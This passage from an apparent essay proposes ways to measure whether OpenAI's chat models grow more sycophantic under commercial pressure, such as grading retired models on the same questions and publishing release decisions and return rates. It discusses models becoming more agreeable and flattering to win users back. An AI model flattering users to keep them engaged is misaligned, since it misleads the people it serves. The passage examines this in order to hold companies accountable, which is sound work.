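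Outsiders could collect some of those scores themselves, as long as OpenAI keeps the retired models in its API. They could give each model the same questions about quarrels, plans and disputed facts, and have people grade the answers. This would show whether GPT-5.1 and its successors became more agreeable when OpenAI made them warmer. Researchers would have to recreate ChatGPT's personality settings, since a model may behave differently without them. If the scores stayed flat through Code Orange and the arrival of advertising, that would be good evidence that internal controls can resist commercial pressure. If they crept up after each improvement, commercial pressure would be outweighing those controls between scandals.

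Companies could publish evidence that only they can collect. After April 2025, OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good, but it isn't known to have held back a model for flattery since then. For each release, it could report whether a sycophancy test led it to reject any candidate that had done best on return visits, and whether staff or the public found each fault first. A few cases in which staff stopped a popular model before anyone outside had complained would be far better evidence that OpenAI keeps its promise than another good score.

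Corrections that lose a company no users or money are weak evidence that it puts honesty before engagement, because it would make them under almost any incentive. A better test is whether it keeps an honest model that users like less. OpenAI partly did this with GPT-5. It kept the new model as the default despite protests, but brought the old one back for paying users and then made the successors warmer. Return rates and sycophancy scores for each step would show how many users it was prepared to lose and how much more agreeable it made the models to win them back, but OpenAI has not published them.
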